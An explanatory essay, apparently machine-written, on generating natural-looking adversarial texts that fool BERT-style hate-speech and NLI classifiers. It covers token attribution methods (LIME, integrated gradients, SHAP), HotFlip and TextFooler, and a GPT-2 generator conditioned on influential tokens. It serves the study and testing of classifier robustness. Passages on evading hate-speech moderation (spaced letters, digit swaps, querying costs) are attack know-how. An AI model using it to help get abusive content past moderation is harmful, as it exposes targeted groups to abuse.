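# Natural-looking adversarial examples for text classifiers, built from token attributions and a conditioned generator

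## What is an adversarial example for a text classifier, and when is it natural?

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a score for each label. Social media platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, and businesses use them to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most of the classifiers discussed here are pretrained language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, that researchers have trained further on labelled examples. These models process a text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word.

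An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier assign a label other than the true one, which for text is the class that human readers assign. The idea came from image classification, where a classifier can give different labels to two pictures that look identical to a person. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that text has no real equivalent, because two different strings of words can always be told apart. Researchers therefore have to decide what requirements an adversarial text must meet besides causing an error, and they have chosen different ones.

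In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) consider an adversarial example natural if it reads as though a person wrote it. Their method first measures which tokens drove a classifier's decisions. A language model then uses those tokens to generate a new text, targeting a different class. Most earlier automatic methods are perturbation attacks, which edit a few characters or words of an existing text (the seed text) until the classifier's output changes.

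Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a definition that suits perturbation attacks. Write F(x) for the label that the classifier returns for a text x. An edited text x′ is then adversarial if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest similarity that the attacker will accept. The true label appears in neither condition. The similarity condition is there to do its work: if the classifier had x right, and x′ means nearly the same thing, then x′ ought to have the same true label as x. A lot depends on whether that inference holds, as will become clear below. For a text written from scratch the inference isn't even available, since there is no x to compare it with, and people have to read the new text and label it.

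### Two tasks and four datasets

Gabriel and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. The first is hate speech detection, which has two classes. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. But definitions vary, and a text's true label depends on which one is used. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, told their annotators to count insults, stereotyping and obscene content as harmful too.

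The second task is natural language inference (NLI). The classifier receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels their relationship as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In an example from the instructions that Gabriel and colleagues gave their annotators, the premise "the woman and the man are playing basketball in the park" entails "the woman is playing basketball", contradicts "the woman is playing soccer", and is neutral towards "the woman loves basketball", which could be true or false.

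Each task comes with two datasets. For hate speech, *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) introduced the collection now known as DynaHate. Its 41,255 entries come from four rounds in which trained annotators tried to write text that a RoBERTa classifier would mislabel. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the new material. From the second round on, half of the entries are small edits meant to flip the true label.

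HateCheck is a test suite of 3,728 short cases, most of them made from hand-written templates, in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful text, and eleven contain harmless text that shares its vocabulary, such as denials of a hateful statement. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers, which labeled about 12% of the negated hateful statements correctly. An example of such a statement is "no member of this group deserves to die".

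Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) through a similar process. They gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and had them write hypotheses until the classifier erred or the tries ran out. Other people then checked the labels of the hypotheses that had caused errors. The process produced about 169,000 examples over three rounds of writing, first against BERT and then against groups of RoBERTa models.

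SNLI-Hard is a subset of an older test set, SNLI, whose premises are image captions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common class. SNLI-Hard consists of the examples this classifier got wrong.

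That 67% illustrates a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. The crowd workers who wrote SNLI often produced contradictions by adding a negation, so words like "nobody" and "never" strongly predict contradiction regardless of the premise. NLI classifiers that also receive the premise seem to rely on the same signals. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of the SNLI test set and 72.7% on the hard part.

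ANLI also shows that natural adversarial examples exist. One of its passages describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the name of the goose. The hypothesis is an ordinary sentence and follows from the passage, but the classifier returned "neutral". Such examples take a long time to produce by hand. Nie and colleagues report an average of 283 seconds of work for each verified example. Gabriel and colleagues present their generator as an automatic extension of this kind of work.

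### What the attacker has access to

How an automatic attack works depends on the attacker's access to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the input changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the output.

In *TextDecepter*, Saxena (2020) distinguishes attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores from attacks that use only the final label. Saxena places content moderation on social media in the label-only category because users never receive a score for what they post. The two perturbation attacks that Gabriel and colleagues chose as baselines need more than the label, since HotFlip uses gradients and TextFooler uses scores.

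### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed the attack in *HotFlip* for classifiers that process text character by character, then adapted it to whole words. Gabriel and colleagues used a word-level version, so the explanation here uses words.

The classifier represents each position in the text by a long vector with one entry for every word in its vocabulary. The entry for the word that actually stands there is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing word a with word b at position i means changing a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1. HotFlip estimates what this would do to the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the classifier's score for the correct label falls. One pass forward through the classifier and one pass back give the gradient of the loss for every entry at once. If g(i, b) is the gradient for word b at position i, then the estimated effect of the swap is

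change in loss ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a).

The attack picks the position and word that make this difference largest. If one swap isn't enough, it uses a beam search, which keeps several promising partial edits, recomputes the gradients for each and adds another swap.

Using gradients is faster because the attacker would otherwise have to run the classifier once for every possible replacement at every position. But the formula is a first-order approximation, so the swap with the highest estimate may not be the most effective one.

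Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the method's character edits had a 98% success rate against an undefended classifier, while the median accuracy of human readers fell by less than two percentage points on the edited texts. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

Readers can't ignore a changed word in the same way. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that if "bad" replaces "good" in "this was a good movie", the classifier should return a different label. They therefore allowed swaps only between words of the same part of speech whose embeddings (the vectors that represent words by their use) had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also left function words unchanged and ruled out swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film review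 sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one scathing review, calling the film's title "terrific" instead of "good" was enough to change the output, which suggests that the classifier relies more on adding up strong words than on the meaning of the sentence.

### TextFooler

The attack that Jin and colleagues built, TextFooler, does without gradients. It first ranks the words of the seed text by deleting them one at a time. If s(X) is the classifier's score for its original label on text X, the importance of a word w is

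I(w) = s(X) − s(X without w),

with an extra amount added when the deletion alone changes the label, equal to the rise in the new label's score. (Deletion is one of several ways to score tokens; a later section compares them.) Function words drop out of the ranking, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

TextFooler then works down the list. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, again by the cosine similarity of embeddings, and discards those with a different part of speech. It tries each remaining candidate in the sentence, uses a separate sentence-embedding model to compare the result with the earlier version, and discards the candidate if the similarity is below the threshold ε. If any remaining candidates change the classifier's label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most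 lowers the classifier's score for the original label and moves to the next word.

By the definition above, this attack works very well. On a set of short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of each text but chose the words at random, accuracy on the film reviews fell only to 68.3%. The choice of words therefore matters a great deal. Gabriel and colleagues build on this observation that a few tokens in a text determine much of the classifier's decision.

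### What the edits do to a sentence

Texts with similar embeddings can differ in meaning. Morris and colleagues sorted the requirements that attacks claim to meet into four kinds of constraint. They illustrated each kind by editing Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" so that it violated that constraint.

| Constraint | Edited line | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning has changed |
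| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb form is wrong |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ from the original |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | A reader may suspect that someone has altered the line |

They made up these lines to explain the terms, but TextFooler's real output has the same faults. It turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

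Bad grammar makes an adversarial example less natural, but a change in meaning can make it not adversarial at all, because the correct label may change along with the classifier's output. Jin and colleagues describe such a case in their error analysis. The premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the hypothesis, "a kid is running", follows from it. If "kid" is replaced with "girl" in the hypothesis, it no longer follows, so the correct label becomes "neutral". A classifier that changes its output from "entailment" to "neutral" is correct, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

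Jin and colleagues had people label a sample of originals and TextFooler's edited versions, and the labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the edits had preserved the passage's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, below their threshold of 4 ("agree"). In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before it. Judges asked which film review sentences a computer had altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

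Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. They used human ratings to set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added the grammar checker as a filter. (They give the original word threshold as 0.5, while Jin and colleagues state 0.7; both are much looser.) Raters now agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning, and the judges' accuracy at spotting altered sentences dropped to 58.8%. But across five datasets, the share of seed texts for which the attack could find a successful edit fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%.

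They also removed the new constraints one at a time to see which had lowered the success rate. Removing the grammar filter hardly changed it, but removing the word threshold raised it back to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Most of TextFooler's apparent success therefore came from replacing words with others that were not close enough in meaning.

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that actually preserve meaning and grammar. I think the limit to synonym swaps matters, because the experiments covered small edits to existing sentences, with BERT as the classifier, and the goose on the rugby field is not that kind of edit. A classifier can withstand nearly every careful swap and still fail on an ordinary sentence that nobody made by editing another.

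Morris and colleagues measure success as the share of seed texts for which a search finds an edit that works. For generated text, the attack success rate is the share of generated examples on which the classifier's prediction differs from the true label. The two percentages have different denominators, so they are not comparable.

### Natural inputs or the worst input

Gabriel and colleagues define naturalness by asking annotators whether a text is coherent, well formed and likely to be human-written. Annotators can judge this from the text alone, so the definition also covers text written without a seed. Constraints on semantics and overlap don't apply to such text because they compare an edited text with its seed.

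They argue that an attack should be judged by how useful its examples are for making a classifier more robust under realistic conditions, as well as by how many errors it causes. Useful examples might, for instance, expose social biases that the classifier has learned. Someone who maintains a classifier of film reviews learns little from its failure on "A grates, lanky flick", since reviewers don't write like that. A failure on a fluent sentence is one that a real user could encounter. Gabriel and colleagues accept that natural examples often cause fewer errors than artificial ones, and consider the trade-off worthwhile.

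One weakness of the definition is that a text can satisfy some of its three parts and not others. For example, a post with digits in place of letters is not well formed, but a person very likely wrote it. An annotator's impression that a text looks human-written is also not evidence of how often similar texts reach a classifier in use.

People who work on security have reason to object to the whole approach. An attacker may need only one input that gets through, and searches for it rather than picking ordinary text at random. On this view, the tester should use every available advantage to find the worst input, and shouldn't require it to be fluent, because attackers don't face that restriction. Ebrahimi and colleagues make a similar argument for white-box access, saying that complete knowledge of the model makes it possible to develop worst-case attacks, which can reveal much larger vulnerabilities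 than black-box heuristics do.

Hate speech detection offers good evidence for the objection. Vidgen and colleagues cite earlier findings that misspellings, digits for letters, shifted word boundaries and appended words can all get hateful text past a classifier. In HateCheck, the two BERT classifiers recognised about 89% and 91% of the cases that state strong hatred in plain words, but only 44% and 38% of the hateful cases with spaces between the letters. The intended readers understand such text even though it isn't well formed. Morris and colleagues describe a parallel case, the illegal distribution of a PDF. The people who download the file know that someone has altered it and don't mind, so a requirement of non-suspicion would be irrelevant.

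The objection also has limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, hold that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for the sake of security must supply at least one realistic scenario to motivate it. Disguised spelling in hateful posts easily meets this requirement. A gradient-guided word swap against a platform's private moderation system is harder to justify, because the attacker would need the model's parameters or a close substitute, and, as Saxena pointed out, outsiders see only the decision. For natural language inference, it is hard to name anyone who would gain from a mislabelled pair of sentences. Without an attacker, the worst-case argument is much weaker, and the errors worth finding are the ones that ordinary text will trigger.

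Naturalness therefore seems a sound standard for NLI but an incomplete one for hate speech, where some of the people writing the inputs are trying to evade the classifier. A low error rate on fluent text would not be evidence that a moderation system can withstand them. NaturalAdversaries could not provide that evidence either, because its generator writes from the influential tokens and the requested label without searching for the most damaging text, and the classifier classifies the result only afterwards.

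## How can a classifier's reliance on particular tokens be measured?

The NaturalAdversaries attack begins with token attribution, which scores each token in a text by how much it contributed to one of the classifier's decisions. TextFooler's deletion score is the simplest kind. Gabriel and colleagues used LIME for the black-box version of NaturalAdversaries and integrated gradients for the white-box version. All three methods compare the classifier's output on the full text with its output on inputs that contain less information, but they remove the information in different ways.

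### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a sentiment classifier for film reviews gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| dull | −2.0 |
| plot | −0.5 |
| never | −0.4 |
| moving | +1.5 |
| wonderful | +2.5 |
| any other word | 0 |

The total s is a logit, which converts into the probability p that the review is positive:

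p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

An empty text has a total of 0 and a probability of 0.5. "The plot is dull" has a total of −0.5 − 2.0 = −2.5 and a probability of about 0.08, so the classifier labels it negative.

On the logit scale, deleting a word changes the total by exactly that word's weight, whichever other words remain. The attributions are therefore −2.0 for "dull", −0.5 for "plot", and 0 for "the" and "is". A negative attribution means that the word counts against the positive class. Reversing the signs explains the negative label instead, and "dull" then has the highest attribution.

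Changes in probability, however, don't necessarily add up across words. Deleting only "dull" raises the probability by 0.302, and deleting only "plot" raises it by 0.043. Those effects add up to 0.345, but deleting both words raises it by 0.424. Deleting words one at a time therefore leaves 0.079 of the change unassigned, even for a classifier this simple.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME approximates a complicated classifier with a linear one like the example above, but only for texts close to the one being examined.

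LIME first makes many copies of the text with random words missing. By default, it draws a random number of words to remove, then draws that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). Gabriel and colleagues masked random tokens instead. LIME then runs the classifier on each copy and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The weights of the linear model are the attributions.

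In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over the copies. For a copy z, f(z) is the classifier's score for the class in question, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present, and π(z) is the closeness weight. Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which keeps the explanation short. Finding the best K words is intractable, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero. LIME then refits the weights of the chosen words by least squares. With more than two classes, as in natural language inference, it explains each class's score separately.

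In the default version for text, closeness depends only on the share of distinct words missing from a copy. Under Mardaoui and Garreau's formula, a copy missing half of them gets a weight of about 0.50, and a copy missing 90% gets about 0.02.

LIME gives −2.0 for "dull" and −0.5 for "plot" when applied to the logits of the example classifier. A linear model with those weights fits every copy perfectly, so the closeness weights make no difference. Mardaoui and Garreau derived a similar result for linear classifiers that use TF-IDF values, which are higher for words that are frequent in a text but rare in the collection. For these classifiers, LIME's attribution for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the classifier's weight and the word's TF-IDF value.

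Because neural classifiers aren't linear, their attributions depend on the closeness weights. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the attribution of the word "came" was negative when the weighting strongly favoured near-complete copies and positive when it favoured them less. They know of no principled way to choose how strong this weighting should be. The attributions also vary from run to run because the copies are random, but they vary less as the number of copies grows.

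LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the highest attributions went to header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were in "Atheism", so it gave the classifier a shortcut of the kind that NaturalAdversaries is meant to exploit.

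### Integrated gradients

Anyone with access to the classifier's parameters can use gradients instead of deleting words. A simple attribution method takes the gradient of the output with respect to a token's embedding and multiplies it by the embedding.

Gradient times input understates the influence of tokens when the classifier is very confident. In the example, "A wonderful, moving film" has a logit of 4.0 and a positive probability of 0.982. The probability curve is almost flat there, with a slope of only 0.018, so the method gives "wonderful" 0.044 and "moving" 0.026, even though these two words account for the entire rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.982.

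Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this problem by averaging gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that should carry no information, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The integrated gradient of token i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα,

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. Each x(i) is an embedding with many entries, and the product adds up their contributions to give one score per token. Gabriel and colleagues used a baseline of pad tokens, the filler that brings texts of different lengths to the same length, with as many pads as the text has tokens. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of steps.

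Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in output between the baseline and the text:

Σ IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′).

In the example, each word's presence rises from 0 to 1 along the path. The logit has the same gradient everywhere, so the attributions are again −2.0 for "dull" and −0.5 for "plot", which sum to −2.5. The probability changes by −0.424 in total while the logit changes by −2.5, so the average slope along the path is 0.170. Multiplying each weight by this slope gives −0.339 for "dull" and −0.085 for "plot". These sum to −0.424, so integrated gradients include the part of the change that deletion left out.

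However, completeness only constrains the total. Scores of −0.5 for "dull" and −2.0 for "plot" would also sum to −2.5, but they would be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also required other properties, such as a score of zero for any variable that has no effect on the output, and argued that such properties single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four alternative sets of requirements, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods.

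### SHAP

Gabriel and colleagues also tried SHAP in early experiments. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the words of a text one at a time and recording how much each one changes the output. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. For a text of M words,

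φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words.

In the example, adding "dull" first lowers the probability by 0.381, and adding it after "plot" lowers it by 0.302, for an average change of −0.341. The same calculation gives −0.083 for "plot", and the two averages again sum to −0.424. These values differ slightly from the integrated gradients.

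The difference can be much larger. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each number half, since the output stays at 0 until both are present. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, so the meaning of "contribution" is partly a matter of choice even when the function is fully known.

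Computing Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every subset of a text's words, which means more than a million subsets for 20 words. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives the same values if it uses a particular weighting, and that it can work from a sample of subsets. Their weighting favours copies of the text that have lost almost all or almost none of their words. They also proved that, among additive attributions, only Shapley values have three properties they consider desirable, one of which is that the attributions sum to the classifier's output. LIME's standard weighting doesn't guarantee these properties. Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found SHAP's results less promising than LIME's, but they give no figures, so the size and nature of the difference are unclear.

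### Settings and costs

For every method, Gabriel and colleagues kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. A 25-token post would yield five influential tokens, which go to the generator along with a label. For LIME, they used 2,000 masked copies of each text and allowed at most 20 features. That limit should matter only for texts longer than about 100 tokens, because 20% of 100 is 20.

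Selecting a fixed share of tokens is crude. If a classifier's decision depends on a single slur, the other four tokens on the list will have low scores, but the generator receives them in the same form as the slur.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Work for one text of n words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, as in TextFooler | Output scores | n + 1 queries |
| LIME, as Gabriel and colleagues used it | Outputs | 2,000 queries |
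| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 2ⁿ queries |
| Integrated gradients | Parameters | Usually 20 to 300 gradient passes |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps of integrated gradients usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total. A translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Gabriel and colleagues don't state how many steps they used.

Every text used to train the generator needs attributions, so the computation adds up. For 10,000 texts, LIME at these settings makes 20 million queries, while integrated gradients need between 200,000 and 3 million gradient passes. A gradient pass takes more computation than a query because it runs backward through the network as well as forward. Either method is feasible on one's own hardware, but LIME's 2,000 near-identical queries about a single post would be conspicuous on someone else's moderation system.

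### Probabilities or labels

Integrated gradients require a score that changes smoothly, such as a probability or a logit. The final label can't be used because it stays constant until it switches, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Ribeiro and colleagues allow LIME's f(x) to be either the probability of a class or a binary indicator of it. Mardaoui and Garreau say that LIME usually receives the probability. LIME's software documentation also specifies a function that returns probabilities, at least for tabular data.

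LIME can run on labels alone, but labels may provide very little information. Suppose the example classifier returns only "negative" for a logit of 0 or below and "positive" otherwise. It then labels every copy of "The plot is dull" negative, however many words are missing. The best linear fit to a constant output gives every word an attribution of zero, so LIME doesn't distinguish "dull" from "the".

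LIME works better on a more balanced sentence. "The plot is dull but moving" has a logit of −1.0, and a copy becomes positive if it keeps "moving" and drops "dull", so LIME can identify both words from the labels. But removing "plot" never changes the label, whichever other words are removed, so LIME can't detect its weight of −0.5.

Gabriel and colleagues say that the black-box attack uses only sampled predictions, but they don't specify whether LIME received probabilities or labels. If the attack needs probabilities, it doesn't fit the label-only setting that Saxena described for social media. An attacker in that setting could instead compute attributions on a substitute classifier, but would have to hope that the real one relies on the same words.

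### Do attributions find what a classifier really uses?

An attribution method is faithful if it gives high scores to the tokens that the classifier actually relied on. Methods often disagree about the same classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT classifies a sentence from a film review. One method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two others, including LIME, give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling score. Nobody knows which score is right, because nobody knows how BERT reached its decision.

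To know which tokens should matter to the classifier, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts and set the labels by a rule. Under the simplest rule, a single token determines the label. In the "token in context" version, that token counts only if a second special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the order of two tokens determines the label. The planted examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

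They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, BERT models trained on the mixed data averaged 99.9% accuracy. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label, and the planted tokens had to be the most important ones.

The main measure was precision, the share of planted tokens that a method placed at the top of its ranking (the top one for single tokens, the top two for pairs). Each rule was planted in three datasets, which gave nine settings in total. The datasets were short film review sentences, full-length film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows the precision on BERT for the toxicity data, the closest of the three to hate speech detection, and the average over all nine settings.

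| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, pad baseline | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The last row suggests a weakness in the white-box version of NaturalAdversaries, which uses a pad baseline. Precision in that row was below 0.5 in eight of the nine settings. More steps didn't help, as the results were the same with 100 and 1,000. When the method worked on logits, replacing the pads with mask tokens, which BERT's pretraining uses to hide words, improved precision in every setting but one. The exception was the single token in short review sentences, where precision fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The assumption that pads are uninformative may be wrong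 here. The inputs between the baseline and the text are also blends of embeddings that don't correspond to actual words, and the classifier wasn't trained on them.

LIME did much better. Its results barely changed between 1,000 and 3,000 copies, so the 2,000 that Gabriel and colleagues used should be enough for texts of similar length. LIME found single tokens almost perfectly but often missed one token of a pair.

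Gradient length, the length of the gradient vector for a token's embedding, was the best method and took the least compute, a single gradient pass. Some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign and can't show which class a token favours. That would be a drawback for NaturalAdversaries too. In "The plot is dull but moving", a score without a sign would rank "moving" second, although the word counts against the classifier's decision.

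Precision is a stricter test than the generator requires, because NaturalAdversaries keeps the top 20% of tokens, not only the first one or two. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The short review sentences average 20 tokens, so the top 20% is about four. With a pad baseline, integrated gradients needed an average of 4 ranks to find a single token, 18 for a token in context and 14 for an ordered pair. LIME needed 1, 7 and 5 ranks, respectively. Keeping a fifth of the tokens would capture many single-word shortcuts, but fewer of the two-word ones.

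These results don't establish how well the attributions worked in NaturalAdversaries. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an older kind of network, the LSTM, with one training run each, and the methods ranked very differently on the two. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT, but in most LSTM settings its precision was around 0.5 and integrated gradients did considerably better. Gabriel and colleagues attacked RoBERTa and DeBERTa, later relatives of BERT that weren't in the test. The test also used planted tokens, which determine the label completely, while an ordinary word such as "never" only makes one label more likely.

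The attack could also succeed with poor attributions, because a classifier that makes many mistakes on new text may misclassify even a text written from badly chosen tokens. Gabriel and colleagues didn't compare their influential tokens with randomly chosen ones, a control that would show whether the attack succeeds because of the attributions or because of these mistakes. A later section covers whether more faithful attributions lead to better generated texts.

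### Words in combination

Even a faithful score for each token leaves out how words combine. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single keyword as the independent cause of a decision may oversimplify, since a language model's output also depends to some extent on these combinations. They suggest that later work could use attribution methods that account for them.

The example classifier ignores combinations of tokens. It gives "The plot is never dull" a logit of −2.9, even more negative than that of "The plot is dull", and the attributions correctly show "dull" as the main cause of the mistake. Suppose a better classifier has the same weights but adds 3.4 whenever "never" and "dull" occur together. "Never dull" then has a logit of +1.0, and the classifier labels it positive.

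Deleting "dull" lowers the logit from 1.0 to −0.4, so deletion gives it a score of +1.4. Its Shapley value is −0.3, the average of that +1.4 and the −2.0 that "dull" contributes without "never". Integrated gradients also give −0.3 if the presence of both words increases together. The methods therefore disagree about which class "dull" supported, although every score is calculated correctly.

Real classifiers have learned such shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text. Neither the "3" alone nor the same four tokens scattered through a review would predict its label. An attribution method might give all four tokens high scores, but the scores wouldn't show that the tokens matter only as a phrase.

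## How does the generator turn those tokens into a new text?

The second stage of NaturalAdversaries is a language model that writes a text from a list of influential tokens and a label. Gabriel and colleagues used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. GPT-2 doesn't treat a list of tokens and a label as instructions by default, so it needs further training on examples in that format.

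### Training on texts that the classifier labelled correctly

The training texts come from the first round of DynaHate for hate speech and the third round of ANLI for natural language inference. The target classifier labels each text, and LIME or integrated gradients scores the text's tokens. Gabriel and colleagues then train the generator only on the texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

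They don't explain why they leave out the texts that the classifier got wrong. Such a text already has the combination that the attack is meant to produce, since its influential tokens pull the classifier towards one class while the text belongs to another. Without these texts, the influential tokens and the label agree in every training example.

Each example becomes one sequence:

x = [attr, z, label, y′, text, S, eos].

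Here z is the list of influential tokens, y′ is the label and S is the text itself. The items attr, label and text are markers that show what comes next, and eos marks the end. For the review "The plot is dull", z could be "dull" and "plot", y′ would be "negative" and S would be the whole sentence. (With so short a text, keeping 20% of the tokens would leave only "dull".)

Training adjusts GPT-2's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss,

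L = −(1/|S|) · Σ log P(S(i) | S(1), …, S(i−1)),

where |S| is the number of tokens in the text and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula shows only the earlier tokens of S as context. But z and y′ come before S in the sequence, so the probabilities depend on them as well.

Suppose GPT-2 gives the four words of "The plot is dull" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.90. If the model learns to give "dull" a probability of 0.8 because the word is on the list, the loss falls to 1.21. Every training text contains all the tokens on its list, so copying from the list reliably lowers the loss.

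The label may help much less. When "dull" is on the list, the review is probably negative, so the label adds little information about the remaining words. The generator could learn to follow the tokens and largely ignore the label, a shortcut like those the attack looks for in classifiers. Training on the label-flipping edits in DynaHate's later rounds might make this less likely, because they put nearly the same words under both labels, but the generator trained only on the first round.

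Training takes little compute. On a single graphics card, one pass through the data took about a minute for hate speech and an hour for natural language inference. The paper's appendix gives two conflicting learning rates, 0.0002 and 0.0004, so anyone repeating the work will have to choose one.

### Reversing the label

Once the generator is trained, the attack prompts it with the influential tokens of a seed text and the label of a different class. For two classes numbered 0 and 1, Gabriel and colleagues write this label reversal as y′ = 1 − y. The influential tokens of a hateful post go into the prompt with the label for harmless text, and vice versa. The generator then produces the text S.

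Reversing the label only makes sense if the classifier labelled the seed text correctly. If it labels a hateful post as harmless, the influential tokens are the ones that made the post look harmless. With the true label reversed, the generator would then have to write a harmless text from harmless-looking tokens, and the classifier should easily label that text correctly. Gabriel and colleagues removed seed texts that were already adversarial from their evaluation, so this case shouldn't affect their results.

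With three classes, the formula 1 − y no longer works. In the paper's sample outputs, neutral is 1 and entailment is 2, which leaves 0 for contradiction. The formula would swap contradiction and neutral but turn entailment into −1, which isn't a class. Gabriel and colleagues give one example for natural language inference, in which contradiction becomes entailment, but they don't state a general rule.

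In that example, the premise is "It was sunny outside" and the hypothesis is that it was too dark to see anything. The example doesn't include the influential tokens, but suppose they are "sunny" and "dark". A generator asked for entailment might write "It was not dark outside". This follows from the premise, but a classifier that has learned to associate "sunny" and "dark" with contradiction could still get it wrong.

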